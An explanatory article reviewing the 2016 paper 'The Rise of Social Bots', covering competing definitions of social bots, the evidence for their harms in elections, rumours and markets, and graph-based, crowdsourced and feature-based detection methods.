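# "The Rise of Social Bots" (Ferrara, Varol, Davis, Menczer and Flammini, 2016)

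## The paper and its definition of a social bot

"The Rise of Social Bots" is a review article about social bots, which are social media accounts run by software, many of them made to look like people. Ferrara, Varol and colleagues (2016) published it in the July 2016 issue of the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, after posting a preprint in July 2014. They argued that social bots are often harmless or even useful, but that people had also used them to infiltrate political debate, manipulate the stock market, steal personal information and spread misinformation. Nobody knew how many social bots there were, so the researchers considered detection an important research problem. They sorted the existing methods into three classes: those that examine links between accounts, those that ask people to judge whether an account is a bot, and machine-learning methods that look for revealing features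 of an account. They expected bot makers and detectors to end up in an arms race like the earlier one over spam.

All five authors (Emilio Ferrara, Onur Varol, Clayton Davis, Filippo Menczer and Alessandro Flammini) did the work at Indiana University in Bloomington. Ferrara was a postdoctoral fellow there and had moved to the University of Southern California by the time the article came out. The same five also built a tool in the field they were reviewing, a public Twitter bot detector called Bot or Not? *BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016) dates the detector to May 2014.

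### The definition, and five accounts to try it on

By 2014 the word "bot" already had too many meanings to be clear. In *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018) trace its use for crawlers that index web pages for search engines, programs that chat, and home computers that malware has hijacked to send spam. Because of this confusion, scholars writing about social media sometimes cite the estimate that bots produce more than half of all web traffic, even though those bots are mostly crawlers, which don't communicate with people.

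Ferrara and colleagues define a social bot as a computer algorithm that "automatically produces content and interacts with humans on social media" while "trying to emulate and possibly alter their behavior". Software, not a person, must produce the posts. It must also interact with people, which excludes crawlers that only collect data. The bot only has to try to imitate people, so one that fools nobody still qualifies. The word "possibly" makes influence optional, so a bot that changes nobody's behaviour can also be a social bot.

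In practice, Ferrara and colleagues use "social bot" more broadly than they define it, for more or less any automated account on social media. Their first example of a benign social bot, in the paragraph after the definition, is "simple news feeds", accounts that collect headlines from other sites and post them. These accounts are automated, but they barely interact with anyone and don't imitate people, so on a strict reading of the definition they are not social bots. Ferrara and colleagues also include a network of bots active in the Syrian conflict, though they say it may have given up mimicking people in favour of drawing attention to irrelevant material.

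An automated customer service responder interacts with people, but whether it imitates them depends on what "emulate" means. It qualifies if answering a question the way a person would is enough, but a clearly labeled responder does not if the bot has to pass itself off as a person. Ferrara and colleagues count customer service responders among the benign social bots without discussing this ambiguity.

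Purchased fake followers are harder to classify. Vendors sell these accounts to people who want to look popular, for as little as $12 per thousand according to Cresci (2020). In *A Decade of Social Bot Detection*, Cresci points out that a fake follower doesn't need to write anything or talk to anyone. An account that only follows its buyer doesn't meet the first half of the definition. Ferrara and colleagues mention the fake follower market, but as a place where bots with convincing personas are valuable. These bots differ from accounts that sit idle. Six years later, Ferrara (2022) listed false accounts and bots as separate categories in *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization*.

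A cyborg is an account run partly by software and partly by a person. Gorwa and Guilbeault quote an early description from 2010, "bot-assisted human or human-assisted bot", and complain that nobody has settled how much automation it takes. The 2016 definition has no threshold for deciding whether someone who schedules tweets in advance is a cyborg, or whether the BBC is one if its account tweets automatically and an editor looks in now and then. Ferrara and colleagues mention cyborgs only late in the article, where they call them bots and concede that detectors based on account features cannot find them.

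Paid human trolls are clearly not social bots under the paper's definition. Workers at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company near St Petersburg, posted political material under invented names. They interacted with people, posed as people they were not and hoped to influence others, but no algorithm wrote their posts. Even this distinction has been hard to maintain outside the research literature. Gorwa and Guilbeault found journalists using "Russian trolls" and "Russian bots" interchangeably, and proposed keeping the word "sockpuppet" for false accounts that a person runs by hand.

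### Benign and malicious bots

Ferrara and colleagues divide social bots by their makers' intent. Benign bots provide a service, such as gathering news or answering customers. People design malicious bots to do harm by spreading rumours, spam, malware, slander or noise on social media. In *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Stieglitz, Brachten and colleagues (2017) reviewed 103 papers on social media bots and found this division widely accepted. They added a neutral class for bots that neither help nor harm, such as accounts that generate jokes.

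A bot built for a benign purpose can still cause harm that its maker did not intend. A news aggregator reposts whatever its sources post and cannot check whether it is true. When a source posts a rumour, the bot spreads it to new readers, and every repost makes the claim look a little more widely believed. Ferrara and colleagues attribute the spread of false accusations on Twitter after the Boston Marathon bombing mostly to bots that retweeted posts without checking them.

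Purpose is also difficult to judge from outside. Gorwa and Guilbeault describe ImpostorBuster, a Twitter bot built to combat antisemitism. After its targets reported it, Twitter took the bot down, apparently for breaking some technical rule, such as a limit on how fast an account may act. A platform that looks only at how accounts operate will see little difference between a bot that recruits volunteers against corruption and one that spreads propaganda.

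### What bots could do by 2016

Early bots mostly posted content, and the volume of their posts made them easy to spot. Ferrara and colleagues warned that bots could now search the web for pictures and information to fill in their profiles, and post at set times that matched the daily rhythm and sudden bursts of real users' activity. To join a topical discussion, a bot picked out the relevant keywords, searched online for matching material and posted it, sometimes adding an automatically written reply. Some bots sought out influential people and sent them questions to get noticed. Others copied identities, using a slight variant of a real username along with the person's photographs and links. The most advanced "cloned" a user's behaviour, contacting that user's friends and posting on the same topics with similar timing.

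The list combines findings from separate studies, so a typical bot may not have had all of these abilities. Some were also much easier to build than others. In *Social Bots*, Grimme, Preuss and colleagues (2017) used about 30 lines of code to write a simple bot that replied to passing tweets, which they estimated would take a reasonably experienced developer less than an hour. They then ran 30 bots on Twitter that were more elaborate. They managed to make these keep plausible hours by having them pause as if for sleep or work, limit how much they posted and vary their timing. They could not automate the writing of credible text well, and concluded that the most cost-efficient arrangement was for software to control the bots' behaviour and for people to write the text.

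Of the abilities on the 2016 list, conversation is the most overstated. Ferrara and colleagues wrote that bots could hold conversations, comment on posts and answer questions. Some bots could do this in some exchanges, but bots of that period could not reliably keep it up. That limit has since gone, and *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes social bots that adjust both their language and their behaviour as they go. These bots are driven by large language models, which are AI systems trained on text that can write and converse fluently.

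### Rival definitions

No definition of a social bot is generally accepted. Cresci attributed this partly to the number of disciplines involved. Computer scientists tend to define bots by technical properties such as activity levels and degree of automation, while social scientists define them more by their political and social effects. The main disagreement is over whether the definition should require bots to imitate humans.

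Stieglitz and colleagues classify bots by intent and by how closely they imitate humans, and count only those with high imitation as social bots. This excludes news bots but includes chat bots and joke-writing bots, even though many of the joke-writing bots state in their profiles that they are bots. Imitation here evidently means behaving like a person, with or without deceit. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, also work from a definition that requires more than automation. The account must also resemble a human user and serve to steer discussion or promote ideas or products.

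Other definitions are broader. *Dissecting a Social Botnet* (Abokhodair, Yoo and McDonald, 2016) calls a social bot an "automated social actor" and expressly includes simple accounts that turn web news into tweets. Grimme and colleagues thought the 2016 definition good but "slightly too tight". Theirs covers partly automated agents and all online media, so even Apple's voice assistant Siri counts as a social bot. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the simplest definition, which is any social media account that is totally or partially automated. That definition doesn't mention imitation, though Menczer co-wrote both that paper and the 2016 article.

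In a 2022 survey, Ferrara defines a social bot as an account that software controls "predominantly or completely", and credits this definition to the 2016 article. But the 2016 definition has no such threshold, and it describes a social bot as an algorithm rather than an account. The change is sensible, since researchers observe accounts and rarely see the code behind them.

There is a good argument for dropping imitation and intent from the definition. Both require a judgement about what the operator was trying to do, whereas automation is a fact about the account, even if outsiders often struggle to establish it. Cresci and colleagues recommend objective criteria for this reason. But the resulting category would include both earthquake alerts and propaganda accounts, so its size would not show how many accounts are worrying.

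Researchers still define social bots differently. *Exploring social bots* (2024) places a definition worded almost exactly like the 2016 one among the most restrictive in use. *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025) includes content and interaction in its definition but not imitation, while Wang and colleagues (2026) include both imitation and influence.

Lawmakers have faced the same choice. California's *Business and Professions Code section 17940* defines a bot as an automated online account where "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts are not the result of a person. This definition excludes most cyborgs and includes no test for imitation. A proposed amendment, the State of California's *AB 410* (2025), would have added a test of whether a reasonable person could believe the bot to be human. A committee held the bill in August 2025, according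 to the California Legislature's *Bots* (2025), and it had not become law by April 2026.

### Who counts as a bot

The table applies three of these standards to the five accounts from earlier.

| Account | 2016 wording, read strictly | Any automation is enough | All or nearly all activity automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| News feed bot | No | Yes | Yes |
| Customer service responder | Depends on what imitation means | Yes | Yes, if no staff step in |
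| Idle fake follower | No | Yes, if software runs it | Yes, if software runs it |
| Cyborg | Unclear | Yes | Only if the person does very little |
| Paid human troll | No | No | No |

These differences affect the statistics because most studies count bots with a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort accounts into bots and humans. A false positive is a human account that the classifier labels a bot, and a false negative is a bot that it labels human. Suppose a sample of 100 accounts contains 80 that people run by hand, 12 that software runs entirely and 8 cyborgs, and a classifier flags the last two groups as bots. If any automation makes an account a bot, the classifier makes no errors and 20% of the sample are bots. If only full automation counts, the same output contains 8 false positives and the true share is 12%. A second classifier that flagged only the 12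 would make no errors under the narrow definition but would have 8 false negatives under the broad one.

Cresci and colleagues accuse Gallwitz and Kreil of such a mismatch. Gallwitz and Kreil checked accounts that Botometer, the later name of Bot or Not?, had scored as bots. Cresci and colleagues say the two labelled as human some accounts that automatically post news headlines, including those of major news agencies. A detector built on the principle that any automation makes an account a bot is right to flag them, and labelling them human inflates its false-positive rate. Under Gallwitz and Kreil's stricter definition, these accounts are not social bots. The objection is fair, and the 2016 article supports it, since its first example was simple news feeds. But the objection does not explain the whole disagreement. Gallwitz and Kreil maintain that the exact definition makes no difference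 to their case against Botometer studies, because most of the flagged accounts they inspected belonged to real people and showed no automation.

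## The harms it described and the evidence for them

Ferrara and colleagues worried that social bots can make a claim look widely endorsed whether or not it is true. People may then believe or share the claim because many others seem to. Programs that monitor social media, such as search engines and automated trading systems, may also react to this apparent popularity.

*Detecting and Tracking Political Abuse in Social Media* (Ratkiewicz, Conover and colleagues, including Menczer and Flammini, 2011) had set out this idea five years earlier by comparing spam with astroturfing, which means faking grassroots support for a person or cause. A spammer usually wants people to click on a link, while an astroturfer wants them to think a group of people agree about something. Users are more likely to believe a message that seems to come from several independent sources, and one person with ten accounts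 can pose as several sources.

Real social signals affect behaviour. In 2012, Science News described a study in which Facebook users were more likely to vote if they had seen the names and pictures of friends who had voted. But those were real friends, and a bot is usually a stranger. False popularity does harm only if people or programs notice it and act differently because of it. Most of the evidence that Ferrara and colleagues cite shows only that somebody tried to create false popularity.

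Buying followers is a simple way to look popular. Panagiotis Metaxas and Eni Mustafaraj, whose work on elections Ferrara and colleagues cite, wrote that changing the number of followers "can affect a viewer's conclusion about candidate popularity", according to Wellesley College's *Computer Scientists Study False Information on Twitter* (2012). In July 2012 the Republican presidential candidate Mitt Romney gained 141,000 Twitter followers in two days. Two researchers then at Oxford found that nearly 27% of the new followers had at most one follower, against about 10% in a comparison group. Many of the accounts were probably fake, but this comparison does not show who paid for them. Science News reported a suspicion that somebody had bought them to embarrass Romney.

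### Elections

The earlier of the two election cases is the January 2010 Massachusetts special election for Ted Kennedy's former US Senate seat. In *The Fake News Spreading Plague*, Mustafaraj and Metaxas (2017) recount how they discovered an attack on the Democratic candidate, Martha Coakley, while collecting tweets about the race. Four days before the vote, somebody created nine Twitter accounts within 15 minutes, with names such as "CoakleyAgainstU". A website registered the same day took a speech of Coakley's out of context to claim falsely that she opposed employing Catholics in emergency rooms.

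The nine accounts were new and had no followers to see ordinary tweets, so they replied to people who were already discussing the election. They sent 929 tweets to 573 users in 138 minutes, or about one tweet every 80 seconds from each account. Every tweet linked to the website. Twitter identified the tweets as automated and suspended the accounts, but by then 143 of the recipients, about a quarter, had retweeted the message. Those 143 people had an estimated 61,732 followers who could have seen the retweets.

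This "Twitter bomb" is good evidence that bots can get real people to spread a message, but weaker evidence that they can make a claim seem popular. The average recipient got fewer than two of the tweets, so most had little reason to think the claim was popular. They may have retweeted it because it concerned an election they cared about.

Google's search results fit the idea better. Google had begun showing recent tweets near the top of its results a month before the election. Anyone who kept repeating a message could keep it there. Mustafaraj and Metaxas found the candidates' supporters doing this, but did not separate bots from real users. Ratkiewicz and colleagues report that the link to the attack website reached the top of the results for Coakley's name. Coakley lost to the Republican, Scott Brown, but Science News judged it impossible to say whether the Twitter bomb had influenced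 the outcome.

For the midterm elections later that year, Ratkiewicz and colleagues built a system called Truthy to look for more such campaigns. It tracked about 305 million tweets between 14 September and 27 October 2010 and kept some 600,000 about US politics. The researchers followed memes, by which they meant hashtags, links, phrases and mentions of a user. They called a meme "truthy" if many of the accounts behind it seemed to be spreading it deceptively, for instance because they looked like bots or fake accounts run by a person. In the first batch they labelled, 21 of 252 memes were truthy.

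Their clearest case of bots was a network of about ten accounts that attacked Chris Coons, the Democratic Senate candidate in Delaware. The accounts posted thousands of tweets linking to one website, and the researchers traced most of them to the person who ran it. To get past Twitter's filters, the bots added different hashtags to identical tweets and meaningless text to the end of the links. They also mentioned the same few popular users, so that these people would think the news came from several sources and pass it on. This is the false popularity mechanism that Ferrara and colleagues describe.

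Other examples were less certain. One user ran two accounts that posted the same tweets, more than 41,000 in all. Another pair, @PeaceKaren_25 and @HopeMarie_25, promoted Republican candidates, and the second retweeted everything the first posted. Menczer told Science News only that he suspected these two were bots.

Ratkiewicz and colleagues did not study votes, but they found that few of the truthy memes spread explosively and that many were failed attempts to start a cascade of retweets. This may understate how well such campaigns work. They warned that a successful campaign soon looks the same as a genuine trend, so their method was better at finding failed ones.

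Ferrara and colleagues write that inflating support for a candidate "could endanger democracy by influencing the outcome of elections", and that "this kind of abuse has already been observed". The abuse is the inflated support, which the 2011 study documents. Neither of the cited cases shows that bots had influenced an election, though the second statement could be read that way.

### The Boston Marathon rumours

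Ferrara and colleagues claimed that the spread of false accusations on Twitter after the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 was "mostly due to bots". They cited a 2013 study of fake content by Gupta, Lamba and Kumaraguru.

Ferrara quotes the main results of that study in the 2022 survey. Of the most viral content about the bombing, 29% was rumours or fake, 51% was general opinion and comment, and the rest was true. The researchers also found many malicious profiles and mapped the interactions between accounts that were later suspended. None of these results gives the share of false posts that bots retweeted, and a malicious profile is not necessarily automated.

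A master's thesis from the same research group, Mittal's *Broker Bots* (2014), did look at bots, and its results point the other way. It used the same collection of 7.9 million tweets about the bombing. Three annotators examined each of the 200 accounts that had tweeted most about it, and Mittal kept only the accounts on which all three agreed, which left 97 bots and 17 non-bots. Mittal then checked how many of the bots had passed on three well-known rumours.

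| Rumour | Users who shared it | Bots among them, out of 97 |
|---|---|---|
| A suspect became a US citizen on 11 September | 2,321 | 2 |
| An eight-year-old girl from Sandy Hook school died while running | 1,743 | 0 |
| Each retweet would earn the victims a dollar | 28,350 | 1 |

Mittal's explanation is that the bots mostly copied reliable sources. Of the 15 accounts they drew on most, 12 had Twitter's verification badge, including the Boston Globe and the BBC. Mittal also concluded that bots pick up rumours late, if at all, but the evidence is thin. Only one bot shared the donation rumour, more than a day after it appeared, but the two that shared the citizenship rumour did so within 7 and 13 minutes of the first tweet.

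The thesis cannot rule out a large role for other bots. More than 3.6 million accounts tweeted about the bombing, and many bots that each posted a few times would not show up among the 200 busiest accounts. The annotators also worked from Twitter profiles, so they probably missed accounts that Twitter had already suspended, which may have been the worst ones. Still, the 97 prolific bots were the kind of automatic reposters that Ferrara and colleagues blamed, and they made 3 of more than 32,000 shares. Neither study's figures support the word "mostly".

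Some of these bots were probably useful. Mittal found that 9.53% of their followers did not follow any of the accounts the bots took their news from. The bots may have given those people, about 59,000 in all, reports they would otherwise have missed.

### Private information

The evidence that bots can obtain private information is better because it comes from an experiment. Boshmaf and three colleagues designed a botnet, a group of bots under one operator, and used it to infiltrate Facebook. They aimed to expose information such as phone numbers and addresses. Many users show these only to their friends, so the bots had to persuade people to accept them as friends.

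Ferrara and colleagues report that over 20% of legitimate users accepted friend requests indiscriminately, and over 60% accepted when they had at least one contact in common with the bot. An operator can exploit this by sending requests to strangers first and then to the friends of those who accept. With 100 requests at each stage, the bot would gain about 20 friends in the first and about 60 in the second.

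The shared contact may not explain the whole difference. People who accept strangers may have friends who do the same, which would have made the second group easier to fool even without a shared contact. The method works for an attacker in either case.

A competition on Twitter also suggested that people readily interact with bots. Science News reported that three teams had two weeks to write bots and release them into a network of 500 users. A bot earned one point for each of these users who followed it and three points for each tweet that mentioned it. The winner, "James M. Titus", ended with 107 followers and 198 mentions.

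Both exercises show that people will connect with a bot they take for a person. This weakness differs from believing a claim because it looks popular, although a shared friend also serves as a kind of endorsement. Neither exercise measured how often criminals were using bots this way.

### Markets

Ferrara and colleagues give three examples of danger to financial markets, and two of them do not involve social bots. On 23 April 2013, a group called the Syrian Electronic Army broke into the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Share prices fell at once. The tweet worked because it came from a trusted source, so it did not need to look popular.

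The second example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of US shares fell about 9% within minutes. The bots were high-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell shares at great speed. Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether these programs had any information from social media.

Cynk Technology had no assets or revenue, but its shares rose from six cents on 16 June 2014 to a peak of more than $21 on 10 July. According to Ferrara and colleagues, an orchestrated bot campaign created the appearance of sustained discussion about the company, trading algorithms detected this and bought heavily, and Cynk's market value reached $5 billion. They add that the losses were real by the time trading stopped.

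"The Rise of Social Bots" cites only one source for the scheme, a story on the news site Mashable, in a footnote to the $5 billion figure. The story's web address dates it to 10 July. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), suspended trading the next day, so the story cannot be the paper's source for how the scheme ended.

Other reports from that week do not mention a bot campaign. Lorenzetti (2014), in *Out of Cynk*, reports that the SEC suspended trading because of "potentially manipulative transactions" and doubts about the information available to investors. Olinga (2014), in *Phantom tech firm worth billions, inexplicably*, quotes an analyst who had found no news or other event to explain the trading. The analyst thought the trading looked like a pump-and-dump scheme, in which insiders talk up a worthless share and sell it to latecomers. Olinga also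 raises the possibility that some investors' algorithms bought the share simply because it was rising, which they would have done even if nobody had tweeted about it.

The SEC later sued Philip Kueber, whom it accused of orchestrating the fraud. The SEC's *Court Enters Final Judgment in Microcap Fraud Case Involving Shares of Cynk* (2018) describes how Kueber hid his control of the company and its shares behind nominees and straw shareholders, people who held shares in name only. The document does not mention bots or social media. The SEC says the suspension prevented Kueber from profiting. In a related criminal case, he pleaded guilty, forfeited $1.2 million and received three years of supervised release.

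The SEC's silence about bots does not show that there were none, because it did not need them to prove its case. But accounts from the University of Southern California, where Ferrara had moved, became more definite about them over time. According to USC Viterbi's *Tainted Tweets*, a 2016 magazine article that quotes Ferrara, Kueber created "an army of bots" to tweet news of forthcoming software, which cost investors over $6 billion. In *What's Going On* (2017), a report on a talk by Ferrara, the university's Information Sciences Institute wrote that someone "nabbed $5 billion" by using bots.

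Neither sum is a believable figure for money lost or stolen. Cynk's market value was the latest share price multiplied by the number of shares, and Olinga notes that only a small number of shares had been traded. People who bought near the peak did lose money, but nobody had paid billions of dollars for the company. The claim that someone took $5 billion also contradicts the SEC's finding that Kueber made no profit from the scheme.

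Without the Cynk case, the argument about markets is a reasonable warning rather than a report of something that happened. The Associated Press hoax showed that traders react to Twitter within minutes, and a trading program that counts mentions of a company cannot distinguish real interest from fake.

### What spreads and what people believe

Ferrara and colleagues list several subtler harms, nearly all of them as things that bots "can" or "could" do. Bots could obstruct public policy by making opposition look like a grassroots movement, deepen political polarisation, or distort the social media statistics used to measure television ratings and scientific impact. The researchers also infer that bots could manipulate emotions, based on a Facebook experiment which found that emotions are contagious on social media.

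An illustration in the article shows who retweeted whom in a debate about vaccination requirements in California, with probable bots in red. According to the caption, it shows how people use bots to affect "and possibly manipulate" the debate. The picture can show that probable bots took part and how often others retweeted them, but not whether anyone changed their mind about vaccines.

Ferrara later studied more than 20 million tweets from the month ending in mid-October 2016, before the US presidential election. According to ISI, people retweeted the more sophisticated bots as often as they retweeted other people, which suggests that most users could not tell the two apart. It also means that bots affected which messages spread. But people often retweet what they already agree with, so a retweet is poor evidence of persuasion. Ferrara said in the 2017 talk that it takes a leap of faith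 to conclude that bots influence how people vote.

Political scientists also expected modest effects. Christian Grose told USC Viterbi that bots might matter "around the margins" of the 2016 election but that people mostly vote on the economy. Four years earlier, Brendan Nyhan told Science News that he did not expect any one rumour to change a presidential race dramatically. He worried more that false claims crowd out better-informed debate. Science News suggested that online influence could have the most effect in smaller elections, where voters may know less about the candidates. The Massachusetts and Delaware campaigns each targeted a race for one Senate seat.

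Campaigns like these can also work without bots. Mustafaraj and Metaxas compared the attack on Coakley with the fake news that spread on Facebook in 2016 and found the same five steps in both. The operators set up a website, created false accounts, found a community that cared about the subject, posted links there and waited for its members to share them. In 2016 some of the operators were young people in Macedonia who wanted advertising income. They joined Facebook groups under invented names and relied on the members to spread their links.

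## How bots are detected

The bots that attacked Martha Coakley were easy to spot because they tweeted the same link over and over. Ferrara and colleagues worried more about bots that behave like people, which leave less obvious evidence. The article describes three classes of detector, which rely on connections between accounts, human judgement and account features. Some systems combine these.

### Links between accounts

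Graph methods search a map of users' friendships for sybils, the false accounts that one operator creates in large numbers. An operator can easily link a thousand sybils to one another, but a friendship with a real person requires that person's consent. If few people consent, only a few links will join the sybils to everyone else.

SybilRank, the article's main example, relies on this shortage of links. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues designed it for networks where friendship is mutual (*Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, 2012). The network's staff pick some accounts they know to be human, called seeds, and the program divides a fixed amount of trust equally among them. At each step, every account passes on all its trust in equal shares to its friends. As *Interpreting Graph-based Sybil Detection Methods as Low-Pass Filtering* (2022) explains, the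 program stops after a small number of steps, which grows only with the logarithm of the number of accounts. It then divides each account's trust by its number of friends, because popular accounts collect more trust just by having more links. Finally, it ranks the accounts, with the most suspicious at the bottom.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal are all friends, and so are three bots, X, Y and Z. Cal has also accepted a friend request from X, which is the only link between the two groups. Ann is the seed and starts with 72 units of trust. In the first step, she gives 36 each to Ben and Cal. In the second, Ben gives 18 each to Ann and Cal, while Cal gives 12 each to Ann, Ben and X, so 12 units reach the bots. The table shows the result after a third step. Its last column repeats the calculation for a network in which Ann has also befriended Y and Ben has befriended Z.

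| Account | Friends | Trust | Trust per friend | Trust per friend with two more links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (seed) | 2 | 12 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| Ben | 2 | 21 | 10.5 | 5.3 |
| Cal | 3 | 25 | 8.3 | 5.3 |
| Bot X | 3 | 6 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Bot Y | 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| Bot Z | 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

With one link between the groups, all three bots rank below all three people. The program has to stop early to get this result, because every account would eventually have about 5.1 units per friend. With two more links, Y outranks everyone and the other bots outrank Ann. The method fails here because people befriended strangers. Many Facebook users did the same in the infiltration experiment, and following strangers is normal on Twitter.

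According to Cao and colleagues, SybilRank depends on sybils having few friends who are real users, and it matters little how well the sybils are connected to one another. Ferrara and colleagues are therefore not quite right when they write that SybilRank identifies densely connected groups of sybils.

SybilRank worked well at first on Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network. About 90% of the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake, compared with about 5% of the accounts that staff inspected because users had reported them. But in a later test on Tuenti, reported in *Íntegro* (Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues, 2015), only 43% of SybilRank's lowest-ranked 20,000 accounts were fake, compared with 95% for the paper's own system, also called Íntegro. Íntegro predicts which real users are likely to accept fake friends, from details such as how many friends they have, and lets less trust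 flow through those users' links. The prediction uses data from victims' accounts, which attackers do not control, rather than from the attackers' own accounts, which they can disguise. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes SybilEdge, a system that detects fake accounts using differences in how people respond to friend requests from fake and real users. It worked on new Facebook accounts that had sent only a few requests.

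The preprint and printed versions of *The Rise of Social Bots* differ on the errors that graph methods make. Some of these methods assume "innocent by association", meaning that an account which interacts with a legitimate user is itself legitimate. Ferrara, Varol and colleagues (2015) wrote in the preprint that this assumption produces many false positives when people connect with strangers, and that these are the worst errors because a platform would rather miss a bot than suspend a real user. The printed article has "false-negative rates" instead and omits the remark about suspensions.

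If a person accepts a bot's request, the rule clears the bot. The printed version is right to call this a false negative, because the bot has passed as human. This is the error that the rule itself produces. A ranking can also produce false positives if the platform suspends a fixed number of accounts from the bottom, since every bot that rises pushes a person down.

### Asking people

In *Social Turing Tests*, Wang, Mohanlal and colleagues (2012) tested whether people could recognise fake accounts from their profiles. They showed more than 1,300 participants real and fake profiles from Facebook and the Chinese network Renren, including messages and photos. The participants were computer science professors and graduate students ("experts"), undergraduates, and workers hired online for about a cent per profile.

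Half of the hired Chinese workers judged no more than 65% of profiles correctly, so the researchers combined individual answers by majority vote, counting a profile as fake if at least half of its testers said it was.

| Profiles | Testers | Real profiles called fake | Fake profiles missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renren | Experts | 0% | 3% |
| Renren | Hired workers | 0% | 63% |
| Facebook, US | Experts | 0% | 9.4% |
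| Facebook, US | Hired workers | 2% | 18.7% |
| Facebook, US | Undergraduates | 2% | 6.25% |
| Facebook, India | Experts | 0% | 16% |
| Facebook, India | Hired workers | 0% | 50% |

"The Rise of Social Bots" praises the near-zero false positive rate and says that hired workers detect enough bots for majority voting to work. It does not mention that the workers missed 63% of the fakes on Renren even after voting. Voting corrects mistakes that only a few workers make, but if most workers take a fake for a real person, adding more votes does not help. When Wang and colleagues simulated adding votes, the Chinese and Indian workers missed slightly more fakes than they had with fewer votes.

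Choosing better workers helped much more. Groups limited to workers who had judged at least 70% of profiles correctly missed at most 10% of the fakes. The researchers then simulated a system that dropped the worst workers and sent disputed profiles to the best ones. It needed an average of six votes per profile and kept both error rates below 1%. A real system would probably do worse, because they tuned this one on the same answers they used to test it. The test also used only fakes that Renren had banned or that had disappeared from Facebook, so it left out any that were still online.

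Ferrara and colleagues doubted that crowdsourcing would be cost-effective for a platform that already had many users. Wang and colleagues estimated that 50 workers could handle Tuenti's 12,000 daily reports for $400 a day, at $1 an hour each. Tuenti's own 14 reviewers cost about $2,240 a day. At the same rates, a network with a billion users would need roughly 4,500 workers and $36,000 a day, which a large company could afford. But this covers only reported accounts. Checking all billion accounts once would cost about $33 million.

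Privacy is a harder problem. If hired workers see only public information, a bot can hide by making its profile private. Wang and colleagues suggested showing workers whatever the person who reported the account could see. This stops people from using reports to expose strangers' private information, but when someone reports a friend, a worker can read what the friend shared only with friends.

### Measuring behaviour

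Feature-based methods use a classifier instead of a human reviewer. Researchers describe each labelled account with a list of numbers, called features, and a learning algorithm finds combinations of features that separate bots from humans. The classifier can then score any new account. Ferrara and colleagues sort the features into six classes.

| Class | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
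| Network | How information spreads around the account | How tightly the users who retweet one another are connected |
| User | Profile details | When the user created the account |
| Friends | The account's contacts | The median number of followers they have |
| Timing | When the account posts | The average time between posts |
| Content | The language of its posts | How often it uses verbs or nouns |
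| Sentiment | The emotion in its posts | How happy the words are |

Bot or Not? used more than 1,000 features to detect bots. The Indiana team trained it on 15,000 accounts labelled as bots, 15,000 labelled as human, and millions of their tweets. The bots retweeted more than the humans did and had newer accounts and longer usernames. They wrote fewer tweets and replies, and other users retweeted them less.

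Ferrara and colleagues report "a detection accuracy above 95%", but this figure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), not the share of accounts classified correctly. The curve shows, for every cutoff score, what share of the bots the classifier catches and what share of the humans it wrongly flags. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen human. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing.

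Accuracy is the share of accounts that the classifier labels correctly at a given cutoff. Suppose five bots score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and five humans score 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The bot scores higher in 24 of the 25 possible bot-human pairs, so the AUROC is 0.96. But accuracy is at most 90% at any cutoff, and only 70% at a cutoff of 0.75.

The score also depends on which accounts the researchers used. They obtained it by cross-validation, repeatedly training the classifier on part of the collection and testing it on the rest, so every test account came from the same collection as the training accounts. The researchers warn in a footnote that newer bots might be harder to detect.

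That collection came from a 2011 study by Lee, Eoff and Caverlee at Texas A&M University. They set up honeypot accounts on Twitter that posted gibberish no person would want to read, and collected the accounts that followed them anyway. Ferrara and colleagues say further inspection confirmed that these followers were social bots. But Lee and colleagues called them "content polluters" in their paper's title, a term that also fits a person who spams by hand. Bot or Not? may therefore have learned partly to recognise spammers, whether or not software ran their accounts. According to Ferrara and colleagues, a classifier of this kind would miss hacked accounts and cyborgs even with perfect labels.

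### Combining evidence

Renren's detectors used records of what each user clicked, which outside researchers rarely have. Real users spent more of their time sending messages and looking at photos and videos, while fake accounts, or sybils, mostly visited profiles and sent friend requests. One system grouped accounts with similar clicking habits and used a few known real accounts to identify the human groups. Ferrara and colleagues call this approach "Sybil until proven otherwise". It can catch a new kind of attack without any examples of it, but a real person with unusual habits may look suspicious. According to Boshmaf and colleagues, the click-based system wrongly flagged 3% of real accounts and missed 1% of fakes. Another Renren classifier, which used features such as how often an account sent friend requests and how many people accepted them, caught 99% of fakes and wrongly flagged 0.7%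 of real accounts.

CopyCatch and SynchroTrap look for accounts that act together. CopyCatch searches for groups that act at nearly the same time, and SynchroTrap also accepts looser timing. Both compare the recorded actions of many accounts and flag accounts whose actions coincide too often. They miss bots that work alone and can mistake real people who organise a campaign for a botnet. Ferrara and colleagues report that both systems produce fewer false positives than network-based methods.

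### The arms race

*A Decade of Social Bot Detection*, Cresci's 2020 survey, describes three waves of bots that broadly fit the arms race Ferrara and colleagues had forecast. Until about 2011, most bots had few followers and were obviously automated. The second wave had more followers and no longer repeated the same messages. Chao Yang and colleagues built a classifier that detected these bots, but it failed on a third wave of more human-like accounts.

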